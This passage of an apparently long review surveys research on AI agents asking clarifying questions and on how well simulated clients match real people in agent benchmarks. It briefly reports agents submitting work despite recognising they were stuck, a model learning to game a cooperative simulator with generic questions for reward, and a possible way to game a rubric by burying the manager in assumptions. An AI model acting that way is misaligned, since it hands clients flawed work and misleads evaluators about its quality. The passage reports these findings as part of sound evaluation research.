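Elfeki and colleagues also describe how each family of models fails. The GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task and built on wrong assumptions. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, many of them too broad. Claude sometimes recognized that it was stuck and submitted anyway. The researchers report this for 45% of the runs in one category of its failures, but that category contained only 20 runs, and Claude had nobody to ask in any of them. When it could ask, the share was 40%, or eight of 20 runs.

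Newer models score much higher. The ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page now lists Muse Wonder 1.0 at about 80% and Claude Fable 5.2 at about 77%. These scores may not be strictly comparable with the original ones, because Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38% in the ranking and 24% in the paper, but that difference is too small to explain the gap between the old and new models.

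HiL-Bench's instructions tell agents to ask a knowledgeable human collaborator when they can't resolve something from the environment, so a high score doesn't show that an agent will think of asking on its own. In τ^τ-bench, where the written brief didn't mention the client, agents asked at most four questions. The harness, meaning the program around the model, may also affect when an agent asks. Scale Labs' *HiL-Dynamics*, a follow-up that ran five harnesses on the HiL-Bench tasks, treats knowing when to ask as an ability of the whole system.

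Elfeki and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, to ask better questions. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that matched an unresolved gap and lost 0.1 for each that was irrelevant or repeated. At the end, the share of gaps it had found was added to its score. They trained it on 120 tasks of one kind and tested it on 30 others.

| Test tasks | Ask-F1 before | Ask-F1 after | Passed before | Passed after |
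|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 18% | 46% | 11% | 24% |
| Software | 4% | 21% | 1% | 7% |

Training on one kind of task also helped with the other. Ask-F1 rose to 30% on database tasks after training on software, and to 12% on software tasks after training on databases. This is good evidence that the model learned something general about asking. The evidence that its finished work improved is weaker, because with 30 test tasks the increases in the pass rate amount to about four database tasks and two software tasks. The reward also penalizes unnecessary questions fairly lightly. In a task with four gaps, finding one earns 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points, enough to offset the penalties for five wasted questions.

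### Which questions are worth asking?

When LHAW's agents could ask a user questions, they recovered part of what they had lost, but the same model asked the questions and did the work. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) separates these tasks. One model writes questions about an incomplete software issue (a bug report or feature request), GPT-5 answers them from the complete issue, and a different model then writes the code. Since the coding model never changes, differences in the results come from the questions.

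The researchers first measured which missing information most reduces the coding model's success rate. They sorted the contents of issues into six categories, removed up to three at a time, and had the model work without asking questions. On 700 shortened issues, its success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. They then estimated each category's contribution with Shapley values, which average the effect of adding that category to different combinations of the others.

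Information about the error, such as the message a program printed when it crashed, had the highest value (0.183). Details of how to implement the fix came next (0.098), ahead of descriptions of what the program should do instead (0.057). The confidence intervals overlap, so Vijayvargiya and colleagues treat the order as a trend.

They also argue that the information people omit most often is not the most valuable. This conclusion is shaky because the paper's text and table disagree about how often each category is missing. The text gives 65% for expected behaviour and 33% for error information, but the table reverses these figures. If the table is right, error information is both the most valuable category and the one people most often omit.

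The ranking applies to bug reports, and a consultant would need a different one. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* offers a rough equivalent for research reports. It tests three agents on three benchmarks, for nine combinations. Removing the scope of the user's question, such as its time period or population, significantly lowered the quality of the report in seven of the nine, and so did replacing technical terms with vague ones. Removing the user's preferences did so in only four. An agent that can ask only one question should therefore usually ask what the report is about rather than how to format it.

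Asking more questions can stop helping because the client can answer a smaller share of them. Vijayvargiya and colleagues call a question answerable if the complete issue contains the answer and the shortened one doesn't. A user can say which Python version is installed, but probably not the order in which the program's internal components run. As the number of questions rose, the answerable share fell and the success rate levelled off. The researchers suggest that irrelevant or unusable material in the coding model's context offsets the benefit of the extra answers.

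They then trained a small model, CLARITI, rewarding it for questions that were answerable, relevant, varied and not already answered in the issue. The results on 250 issues were as follows:

| Who asked the questions | Success | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but with the complete issue | 41.6% | 0 |

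CLARITI resolved only three more issues than GPT-5, so their success was effectively equal, but it asked 41% fewer questions. About 26% of CLARITI's questions were about the error, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. CLARITI also recovered three-quarters of the success lost to missing information, which is strong evidence that asking improves the work in this setting.

The reason for the improvement is less certain. Without the reward for answerable questions, success was only 24.4%, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions are actively harmful. But the measured share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, and GPT-5 nano reached 29.6% success with the same 34% share. Something else about the questions probably got worse.

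### What a question costs

Counting questions is a crude way to measure the burden on a client, because a question that asks for several things counts the same as one that asks only for a version number. For one bug report about PDF output, GPT-5 nano used a single question to ask for the exact build procedure, the commands, the settings file that controls them and any custom scripts.

Counting turns has a similar weakness. Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, removed or blurred information in 750 short programming problems and had agents question a scripted user. They then calculated the average turn in which each agent recovered a missing fact, counting only the facts it recovered. GPT-5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing facts and averaged 1.49 turns, while Qwen2.5-Coder averaged 2.40.

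The average excludes facts the agent never recovers, so an agent that recovers one easy fact with its first message and then stops asking gets a perfect 1.0. Li and colleagues therefore also report a score that combines the number of turns with the share of facts recovered. Neither score distinguishes a short message from a questionnaire.

The writer of a client sheet could directly estimate how long each answer would take the client. The audit manager can state his confidence level in ten seconds, but he might need half an hour to find out why last year's sample was so small. If the sheet listed these times, a grader could add up how many minutes of the client's time an agent had used. An agent that looked in last year's file before asking would then score better than one that sent the manager to look.

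### When should the agent ask?

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how the value of an answer changes as the work proceeds. For 84 of LHAW's incomplete tasks, they inserted the missing information into the conversation after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the usual number of actions, as if the user had just remembered it. The agents couldn't ask questions, so the result doesn't depend on how well they ask. The table gives the share of tasks with at least one success in three attempts, for two kinds of missing information.

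| Benchmark and missing information | Never received | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Known from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

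On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal almost immediately was nearly as good as having it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone by 30% of the way through the task. Information about which file or database to use lost its value more gradually. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests code repair, a late answer about the goal still helped a great deal. Answers that arrived at 70% and 90% beat no answer there for every kind of information, although the paper's abstract states that clarification after the midpoint is worse than never asking. Each row is based on only 18 to 28 task-model pairs, so differences of a few points mean little.

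Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany in which agents could ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers conclude that no model asks at the best time. But the evidence that information about the goal helps most early in a task comes mainly from MCP-Atlas. On TheAgentCompany, agents succeeded so rarely that the timing of this information made no clear difference.

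The advice to ask early also has to account for HiL-Bench's finding that agents can't see most gaps until they have explored the task. An agent can ask the audit manager at once whether he wants a sample size or a full testing plan, but it may need to open the spreadsheet before it can ask whether the 40 cancelled invoices belong in the population.

### Succeeding once or every time

HiL-Bench, LHAW and the timing experiments all count a task as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeds. This is a fair test of whether an agent can do a task at all, but a client who commissions one report gets only one attempt. τ-bench's pass^k is stricter because all k attempts must succeed.

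An agent that succeeds in six of eight trials has an estimated 0.75 chance of succeeding in a single trial. Its pass^4, the estimated chance that four trials all succeed, is about 0.21, because 15 of the 70 ways to choose four of the eight trials contain no failure. (Raising 0.75 to the fourth power gives 0.32, but this overestimates pass^4 on average when there are few trials.) HiL-Bench's measure requires only one success in three trials. The same agent would score 100% on it, because only two of the eight trials failed, so any three must include a success.

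Reliability matters especially with a simulated client because the client's wording varies between runs. The model playing the audit manager may write "90% confidence, 10% tolerable error" in one conversation and "nine in ten is fine, and I can live with errors up to a tenth" in the next. An agent that understands only the first wording will do well on average but still fail many real clients.

pass^k also compounds the effect of the simulator's mistakes. In the τ²-bench audit, the simulated customer made an error that prevented success in 12% of retail conversations. At that rate, even a perfect agent would complete four conversations in a row only about 60% of the time. Longer streaks make this worse. *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) describes Microsoft's ThinkingBox, which tests whether agents can succeed twenty times in a row. An agent that succeeds 97%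 of the time would manage that only about 54% of the time.

HiL-Bench avoids the problem by returning the same stored answer every time, but that also removes the variation in wording. Running each task with both stored answers and a conversational client would help separate the causes. If an agent succeeds consistently with stored answers but erratically with a conversational client, either the agent or the client is having trouble with the conversation, and reading the failed transcripts can show which.

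### When is an assumption better than a question?

An agent that notices a gap can choose a value, tell the client and carry on instead of asking. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* measured how often research agents do this when nobody has warned them that a question may be incomplete. It sorted each run by whether the agent asked for clarification, stated an assumption or showed no sign of noticing the gap. The table covers the questions with the most information removed.

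| Agent | Benchmark | Asked | Assumed | Did not notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | ResearchQA | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | ResearchQA | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | ResearchQA | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| DR Tulu | DeepResearch Bench | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | DeepResearch Bench | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | DeepResearch Bench | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

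Failing to notice was usually the main problem. The study can't show whether the agents that stated assumptions should have asked instead, because the agents that did ask got no answers.

As a rough guide, asking is worthwhile when p × L is greater than c, where p is the chance that the assumption is wrong, L is the time it would take to fix, and c is the time the client needs to answer. If the agent wrongly assumes 95% confidence and a 5% tolerable error, the audit staff waste about 40 hours. Even a 5% chance of that mistake wastes two hours on average, so the agent should ask if the manager can answer in a minute. A wrong typeface takes only two minutes to change, so the agent shouldn't interrupt the manager to ask about it.

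The harm from a wrong assumption also depends on when the client sees it. If the agent writes "I'm using 95% and 5% unless you tell me otherwise" before anyone tests a row, the manager can easily correct it, or ignore the message if he agrees. The agent could also put both values in cells at the top of the spreadsheet, so that the sample size updates when he changes them. The same assumption in a footnote to the finished test results is nearly useless. Stating an assumption therefore works best when the client is slow to reply, the agent has a likely value in mind, and the client will see it while changes are still easy.

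Most current scoring methods give agents little credit for stating their assumptions. HiL-Bench treats a stated assumption as an unresolved gap, which is reasonable because its annotators chose gaps that nobody could guess. The study of research agents based its rubrics on the complete question, so a report that disclosed a wrong assumption earned no extra credit for doing so. The errand benchmark MultiVerse is closer to office practice, since its simulated user may correct a wrong value if the agent states it before acting.

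The audit rubric could include a line that earns part of the marks given for asking: "If the workings use other values, the agent told the manager which ones before the testing began." An agent could game this too, by sending the manager forty assumptions and leaving him to find the two that matter. The time he spends reading them should count toward his burden, just as time spent answering questions does.

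## Do simulated clients behave like real people?

In the studies of questioning above, the agent always got its replies from a language model or a set of stored answers. If the model playing the audit manager reveals his 90% more readily than a real manager would, an agent can score well without being good at asking. A simulator's fidelity is how closely it matches real people, both in its behaviour and in the success rates agents achieve with it. Two research teams have measured fidelity by replacing τ-bench's simulated customers with real people, so the best evidence comes from customer service tasks for shops and airlines.

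### 451 people in the customer's place

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and 31 language models play the same τ-bench customers. The researchers recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that finds participants for research. Each participant read a customer's private instruction, chatted with the agent as that customer, and filled in a survey about the service. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, which gave 495 conversations. The agent was GPT-5.2 for both people and models, so differences in the results come from the customers.

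The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people as clients. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones.

The transcripts suggest why. In one task, a customer named Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for his name, postcode and order number, the person playing him typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later "I am not sure" when asked which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the same details in full sentences, said it didn't remember the order number, and later confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in a single message. GPT-4o needed three turns, compared with eight for the person.

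The same habits appear in the averages. The last column scores the match between GPT-4o and people using the formula explained below.

| Share of the customer's turns that | People | GPT-4o | Match (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain a polite word such as "please" or "sorry" | 15.3% | 49.0% | 48 |
| Have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | 7 |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 67 |
| Suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61 |

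Simulators also give more detail per turn than people do. UserLM-8B, a small model trained to imitate users, included 4.8 names, numbers or other identifiers per turn, compared with 2.6 for people. When the agent opened the wrong booking in an airline task, the person repeated "Wrong reservation" and said little else, while GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologized and suggested starting with another booking. Customers who respond to an agent's mistakes by suggesting a way to proceed make its job easier.

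### The User-Sim Index

Zhou, Sun and colleagues combine these comparisons in the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100. For each measured habit, such as the share of polite turns, they compare the simulator's value M with the human value H:

match = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

The match is 100 if the values are equal and falls as the difference between them grows. The researchers average the matches within four groups of habits: communication style (D1), how much information the customer gives and when (D2), clarification (D3), and reaction to errors (D4). Two more parts cover results and opinions.

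- Calibration error (ECE) sorts the tasks into five levels of difficulty, takes the gap between the agent's success rate with the simulator and with people at each level, and averages the gaps. It is 0 if the rates agree at every level.
- Evaluation (Eval) measures how closely the model's answers to the survey match people's answers.

The index is the plain average of the six parts:

index = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

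People score 92.7 when the researchers compare the three groups with each other, so this is the practical ceiling for simulators. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scores 76.0. The widest gap is in communication style, where people score 87.4 and no simulator in the main results scores above 60.8.

Parts of the index are rough. The program detects frustration by matching words, and it counts matches in every turn, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake. D4 therefore measures how often customers sound annoyed rather than how they react to a particular error.

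The index also compares averages over many conversations, so it can miss serious faults in individual ones. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested the existing measures by planting ten faults in simulated users, including pursuing a different goal and approving broken work. The behavioural part of the index detected none of the ten, although it was not designed for the sessions they used, in which people build apps and documents. Their own measures could also miss faults when averaged. Ordinary simulated users talked for longer than real ones, so cutting their conversations short made them look more lifelike on average, even though they then left before checking the work.

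### Why a more capable model may be a worse client

Newer and stronger models often scored lower on the index than older ones.

| Played by | Index | Reaction to errors | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.7 | 93.5 | 0.081 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.0 | 87.6 | 0.119 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.7 | 76.9 | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.5 | 88.1 | 0.172 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.0 | 59.3 | 0.129 |
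| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.7 | 45.3 | 0.101 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.3 | 48.9 | 0.081 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 59.2 | 44.9 | 0.139 |

Models with greater general ability scored higher on the index only in OpenAI's GPT series. The researchers measured general ability by rankings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Voters there presumably like complete, clear and courteous answers. A model trained to write such answers has learned to behave like a good assistant rather than like a customer who types "Daiki Johnson 80273".

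Ability still matters for a simulator, because it has to remember and follow its instructions. Four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate users or sound human scored only 46.9 to 67.2. The agent also succeeded less often with these models than with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complex instructions, not to realism.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet has one of the lowest indexes, but the last column of the table shows that the agent's success rates with it were as close to the rates with people as the rates with two different groups of people were to each other. GPT-5.1 sounds more like a customer but gives more misleading success rates. For predicting how often an agent will succeed, calibration probably matters more than the index as a whole. However, a simulator can match the human success rate without behaving like a person,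 for example by being too helpful at one point and too stubborn at another.

### Telling the model to act more like a person

Zhou, Sun and colleagues described the differences to GPT-5-mini and asked it to correct them, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on 50 tasks. The new prompt told the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back, and show frustration after errors.

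| Measure | People | Usual prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite turns | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| Share of words in the first two turns | 32.0% | 43.0% | 38.0% |
| Uncertain turns | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Turns with a dash | 1.7% | 59.0% | 73.0% |
| Emotional turns | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Turns that suggest a different approach | 12.0% | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |

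The prompt brought politeness and the share of words in the first two turns closer to the human figures, but it increased the use of dashes, which were already far too common. The instruction to show frustration failed. GPT-5-mini already expressed uncertainty about as often as people do, and an instruction to express uncertainty made it do so more often than they do. The prompt named the habits but did not specify how often people show them.

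The fall in the index makes the change in behaviour look larger than it was. The score for reaction to errors dropped from 73.6 to 50.1, which accounts for 3.9 of the 6.3 points lost. That score depends on rare events. When emotional turns fall from 1.3% to 0.7%, a difference of about one turn in 170, the match falls from 100 to 70. The worse calibration is more troubling because it means the agent's success rates moved further from the human ones. The researchers describe the test as small and do not conclude that prompting can never work.

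A systematic search for better instructions has done more to make simulated customers seem human. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) tested "persona policies", which add varied human habits to a simulated customer, on retail tasks from τ²-bench. Twenty participants read conversations and judged 80.4% of the customers with persona policies to be human, compared with 80.0% of the real people and 46.5% of the benchmark's usual simulated customers. However, the participants saw only the messages, and a simulated customer that sounds human may still make different decisions from a real person, such as accepting a refund that the person would have refused.

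### What people thought of the service

The participants' survey answers also cast doubt on τ-bench's automatic reward, which compares the final database with an answer key. Participants rated 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 as successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall quality were almost the same for both rewards.

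Some of the disagreement between the reward and participants' judgments is reasonable on both sides, because the two measure different things. When the shop's rules forbid what the customer wants, a correct refusal gets full reward but leaves the customer without a refund. People reported such a refusal in some conversations, and 81% of these had a reward of 1. Conversely, a participant may be happy with an exchange that differs from the instruction, because she misread the instruction or didn't mind the difference.

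A simulated customer's ratings can't replace a person's. GPT-5.1, which the researchers examined closely as a typical case, rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did by 55% of the scale, and its overall performance higher by 18% of the scale. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. A simulated client who reviews drafts may similarly overrate how pleasant they are to read while judging their completeness fairly well, but the study didn't include draft reviews.

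### Easy tasks, hard tasks and different speakers

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited about 360 participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to study differences among real people. Each participant played the customer in four of 18 τ-bench retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent.

The same agent scored differently depending on which model played the customer. Across all 115 retail tasks, its success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That gap of nearly nine points is larger than many of the differences between agents that people use such benchmarks to measure. Two agents' scores are therefore comparable only if the same model played their customers.

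The human study used 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. The researchers set the levels by running every task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer and counting the successes. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks that had failed all five runs, and 39.0% of the time on tasks that had succeeded in three of the five (60%). The simulated customers therefore made the hardest tasks look too hard and some mid-level tasks look too easy.

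The result for the hardest tasks is partly due to the method. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so some tasks in the 0% group had true success rates above 0%. Rerunning the simulator on the chosen tasks would have made the comparison fairer. This problem can't explain the drop from 60% to 39%, because chance would tend to move those tasks up toward the overall average of about 68%. However, that drop is based on only three tasks.

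Calibration also differed between groups of speakers. In the table, a lower calibration error means that results with simulated customers better predicted the agent's success with that group.

| Participants | Agent's success | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
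| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The American gap in success remained after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, and it was widest among people over 55 (52.1% against 33.4%). The differences between countries were not statistically significant. The study recruited White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, so it can't separate the effect of dialect from other ways the two groups may differ.

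One standard simulator produces one success rate per task, so it can't match two groups whose success rates with the agent differ by 11 points. Varying the simulator might help, but attempts to do so have had mixed results. A prompt that limited polite phrases improved calibration for speakers of African American Vernacular English by 4.9 points and for Indian participants by 6.2, but made it worse for speakers of Standard American English by 2.4. Giving the model an Indian name and city improved calibration for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but a Kenyan name and city made it worse for Kenyans by 8.6.

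Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers to see who was at fault.

| Cause of the failure | Simulated customers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

A developer who looked only at failures with simulated customers would mostly fix the agent's mistakes in carrying out requests. With real people, more failures began with an ambiguous, incomplete or wrong request, and the agent needed to notice the problem. Simulated customers also cause failures, as the earlier audits of simulator errors showed, but they appear to do so in other ways.

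### Tutoring and document writing

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to professional work than the studies of shops and airlines, which have nothing like a deliverable. It collected 909 conversations in which 107 people used an AI assistant either to learn mathematics or to write a document. The documents were emails and letters, blog posts, and creative writing. People picked a topic or brought their own, answered at least six questions about what they wanted to say, and then watched the document change as they worked with one of nine assistants. Conversations typically lasted more than 20 minutes. At the end, people rated both the document and the interaction from 1 to 10.

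GPT-4o then played the role of each person working with the same assistants, and another copy of GPT-4o rated the results. The researchers grouped the ratings by assistant and by document type or problem difficulty, then averaged each group, which gave 27 averages for each kind of task. They compared the human and simulated averages using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the groups are in the same order in both sets and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

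| Task | Simulated user | Words per message | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | Reasons before replying, no profile | 89.5 | 0.61 |
| Tutoring | With the best profile | 23.5 | 0.77 |
| Tutoring | People | 15.5 | – |
| Documents | Reasons before replying, no profile | 123.9 | 0.55 |
| Documents | With the best profile | 58.2 | 0.70 |
| Documents | People | 32.6 | – |

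A profile is a model's description of one real person, based on that person's conversation. It can cover what the person knows or prefers, how they write, and how they interact, for example whether they give feedback or ask for explanations. Profiles with only the interaction habits worked best for tutoring, while full profiles worked best for document writing, probably because users of a writing assistant have to say what they want as well as react. GPT-4o was the best model for tutoring and Gemini 2.0 Flash for document writing.

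This is encouraging for anyone who writes detailed client sheets. It seems to conflict with the failure of the persona prompt, but that prompt gave every customer the same list of human traits, while each profile described a particular person and, in some versions, set a range for message length. But as Dou and colleagues added information to the profiles, the simulators followed the interaction habits less reliably.

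The correlations somewhat overstate how well the method works. Each profile comes from the conversation that the simulator then imitates, so the test shows that notes about a known person help a model replay that person, but not that a model can predict a new client. In document writing, people gave similar ratings to all the assistants except two weak ones, which are easy to rank last. In a later test of 18 assistants with simulated users, 17 scored between 8.82 and 9.10 for interaction on documents. Scores for the finished documents varied more.

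People also disagreed with each other. In 186 cases where two people had used the same assistant on the same document topic, their ratings of the interaction differed 78.5% of the time, and by more than one point in 41.9% of cases. A simulated client whose ratings matched one person's exactly would often have disagreed with the other, so having many different client sheets matters more for a benchmark than having a perfect one.

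### Clients who are difficult on purpose

If ordinary simulators are too easy, researchers can make them harder, but the task must still be possible. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) simulated customers who ask for services the agent can't provide, chat about unrelated matters, get angry at failures and delays, or send fragments such as "Book train, 2".

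To keep the task fair, a program splits the customer's goal into pieces of information and tracks which ones the customer has delivered. If the customer tries to leave early, the program makes it deliver the rest. If a message breaks off halfway, the missing part counts as undelivered and the customer still has to send it. A model then checks that the agent received everything, and the researchers rerun any conversation that fails the check.

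Chatty customers reduced agents' success rates the most, by a relative average of 29% across five agents and two benchmarks. GPT-4.1-mini, the most robust agent, completed 45.5% of the τ-bench tasks with cooperative customers, 39.5% with chatty ones, and 33.8% with customers who were both chatty and impatient. Part of the drop came from a limit of 30 steps per task. The chatty customer complains when the agent ignores its chat, and every complaint and apology uses up steps. A talkative client also takes up a human consultant's time, but the consultant seldom has a fixed number of messages.

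Telling a model to play a difficult client lowered the agent's success rate less than using separate programs to produce the difficult behavior. On a set of booking tasks, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded 87.6% of the time when the prompt described a chatty customer who writes in fragments, and 76.1% when separate programs produced those habits. Nine annotators found the version with separate programs more realistic about 70% of the time.

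Shim and colleagues chose the habits in advance, whereas the persona search that Xie and colleagues published in October 2026 looks for the habits that a particular agent handles worst. In that search, a persona describes how the client communicates in general, without details of any one task.

1. The agent works on a few tasks with a client who has the current persona.
2. A model reads the conversations, looks for signs of weakness in the agent, and rewrites the persona to press on one of them.
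3. Automatic checks reject a persona that is unclear, refers to a particular task or repeats an earlier attempt.
4. The new persona survives only if the agent does worse with it, and if few of the failures come from the client breaking the task.
5. After several rounds, the researchers test the most damaging persona on tasks that the search never used.

GPT-5.4 did worse by 5.8 to 33.7 percentage points in all 12 settings, which included customer service, deliveries, mathematics and programming. People reviewed 150 of the failed conversations that had passed the automatic checks. They judged the task still valid in 148 and found an error by the agent in 143.

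Most of the personas that emerged are undramatic. In customer service, clients commonly gave little information at a time, added requests one by one, or asked to go one step at a time. Agents then tended to stop looking at options before they had heard everything, or to believe something the client said without checking it. An ordinary audit manager would fit this pattern if he mentioned the confidence level at once but the tolerable error only after the agent had started.

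The search finds an agent's worst client, so its results don't show how well agents do with typical people. The results also depend on which model plays the client. When another model played the personas found with GPT-5.4, the drop on phone-support tasks shrank from 25.3 points to less than five, so part of the original drop evidently came from how GPT-5.4 acted out the descriptions. On airline and retail tasks, clients with these personas scored higher on the User-Sim Index than the usual simulated customers, but lower than people.

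### How much of this applies to professional work?

Zhou, Sun and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to coding, research, clinical work or open-ended conversation, and that each setting needs its own comparison with people. They studied mostly English-speaking Americans pretending to be customers, with one agent and three conversations per task.

A participant given a τ-bench instruction is pretending to be a customer, just as the model is, and both follow instructions someone else wrote. Participants can misread the instructions, forget part of them or lose interest, which probably explains some of the failures that Seshadri and colleagues blamed on customers. The pretending matters for professional work because real clients make different mistakes. The manager of the golf club can't misread his own wishes, but he can be wrong about what he needs or not realize it until he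 sees a draft. Neither study tested that, so the 14-point gap between people and the easiest simulators could be larger or smaller with real clients.

The direction of some differences between simulated and real clients is more likely to carry over to other tasks. In Wang, Geng and colleagues' *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), 146 people planned trips, meals, gifts or new skills with an AI assistant, using their own tastes and habits rather than an invented customer's. The researchers compared 2,124 of these conversations with 1,856 simulated ones. People more often worked step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts. The comparison is loose because the two sets used different tasks and partly different assistants. Still, models said too much too early in shopping, tutoring, document writing and planning.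 The likely cause is their training as assistants, which would be the same if they played an audit manager.

A strict disclosure rule can stop a simulated client from volunteering all the information on its sheet, but it doesn't stop the client from accepting a weak draft or politely working around the agent's mistakes. Those habits may matter more than oversharing when the client has a report to review.

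Zhou, Hsu and colleagues came closest to testing simulators against real clients. In 351 sessions, 348 people worked with agents on web apps, games, designs and automated workflows that they wanted for themselves. The researchers then replayed the sessions with six simulators. They checked whether each simulator's reactions ranked the agents as the real users' reactions did, whether its habits matched those of the users as a group, and whether it kept to the goal, requirements and manner of the person it represented. The simulator from SimulatorArena came closest to the users' ranking of the agents, while the researchers' own, which works from a detailed profile of each session, did best on the other two measures. A language model classified the reactions of both real and simulated users, so any bias in that model could affect both sides of the comparison.

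There is even less evidence for law, medicine and consulting. ReqElicitGym's comparison with recorded interviews may have used students as clients. In a proper test, people who had commissioned a piece of work would answer an agent's questions and judge its drafts. A simulator would then do the same, using a sheet written before those conversations.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues still recommend simulators, which are fast and repeatable, for comparing many agents on many tasks. They recommend then having people complete a smaller set that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard tasks. They say benchmark reports should state whether the agents' ranking and the main conclusions stayed the same with people. They also recommend using one set of human conversations to improve a simulator and another to test it.

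The costs favour this division of labour. In SimulatorArena, a conversation about a document cost $6.50 with a person and about $0.10 with a simulated user. At those rates, testing ten agents on 200 tasks would cost $13,000 with people and $200 with simulators. Using simulators on all 200 tasks and also people on 50 of them would cost $3,450. Real audit managers would charge far more than crowd workers.

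A subset of that size can detect only large errors. If an agent succeeds on 64% of 50 tasks, the 95% confidence interval extends about 13 points either way. That estimate is barely precise enough to detect a gap as large as 63.6% versus 77.8%, and far too imprecise to show which of two agents is better when they differ by a few points.

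## What do agents learn from training with simulated clients?

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to train a small language model to ask τ-bench's simulated customers for missing details. In early runs, the model learned to keep asking generic questions like "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" These questions earned high rewards because the simulated customer was cooperative and answered each one by revealing the next part of its hidden goal. The habit did not help on harder tasks, where the model had to work out which detail was missing.

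An overly cooperative client inflates an agent's score in a test. In training, it also changes how the agent behaves afterwards.

### The training loop

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, use a typical version of the loop. Applied to a professional task, it would work like this:

1. The simulated client receives its sheet, and the agent receives only the brief.
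2. They exchange messages until the client ends the conversation or they reach a limit, which is five exchanges for Suh and colleagues.
3. A program or a judge model scores the result. It may see the client's sheet, so that it can check whether the agent met the hidden requirements.
4. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the training program compares each score with the average.
5. The program adjusts the agent so that the messages in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. The simulator doesn't change.

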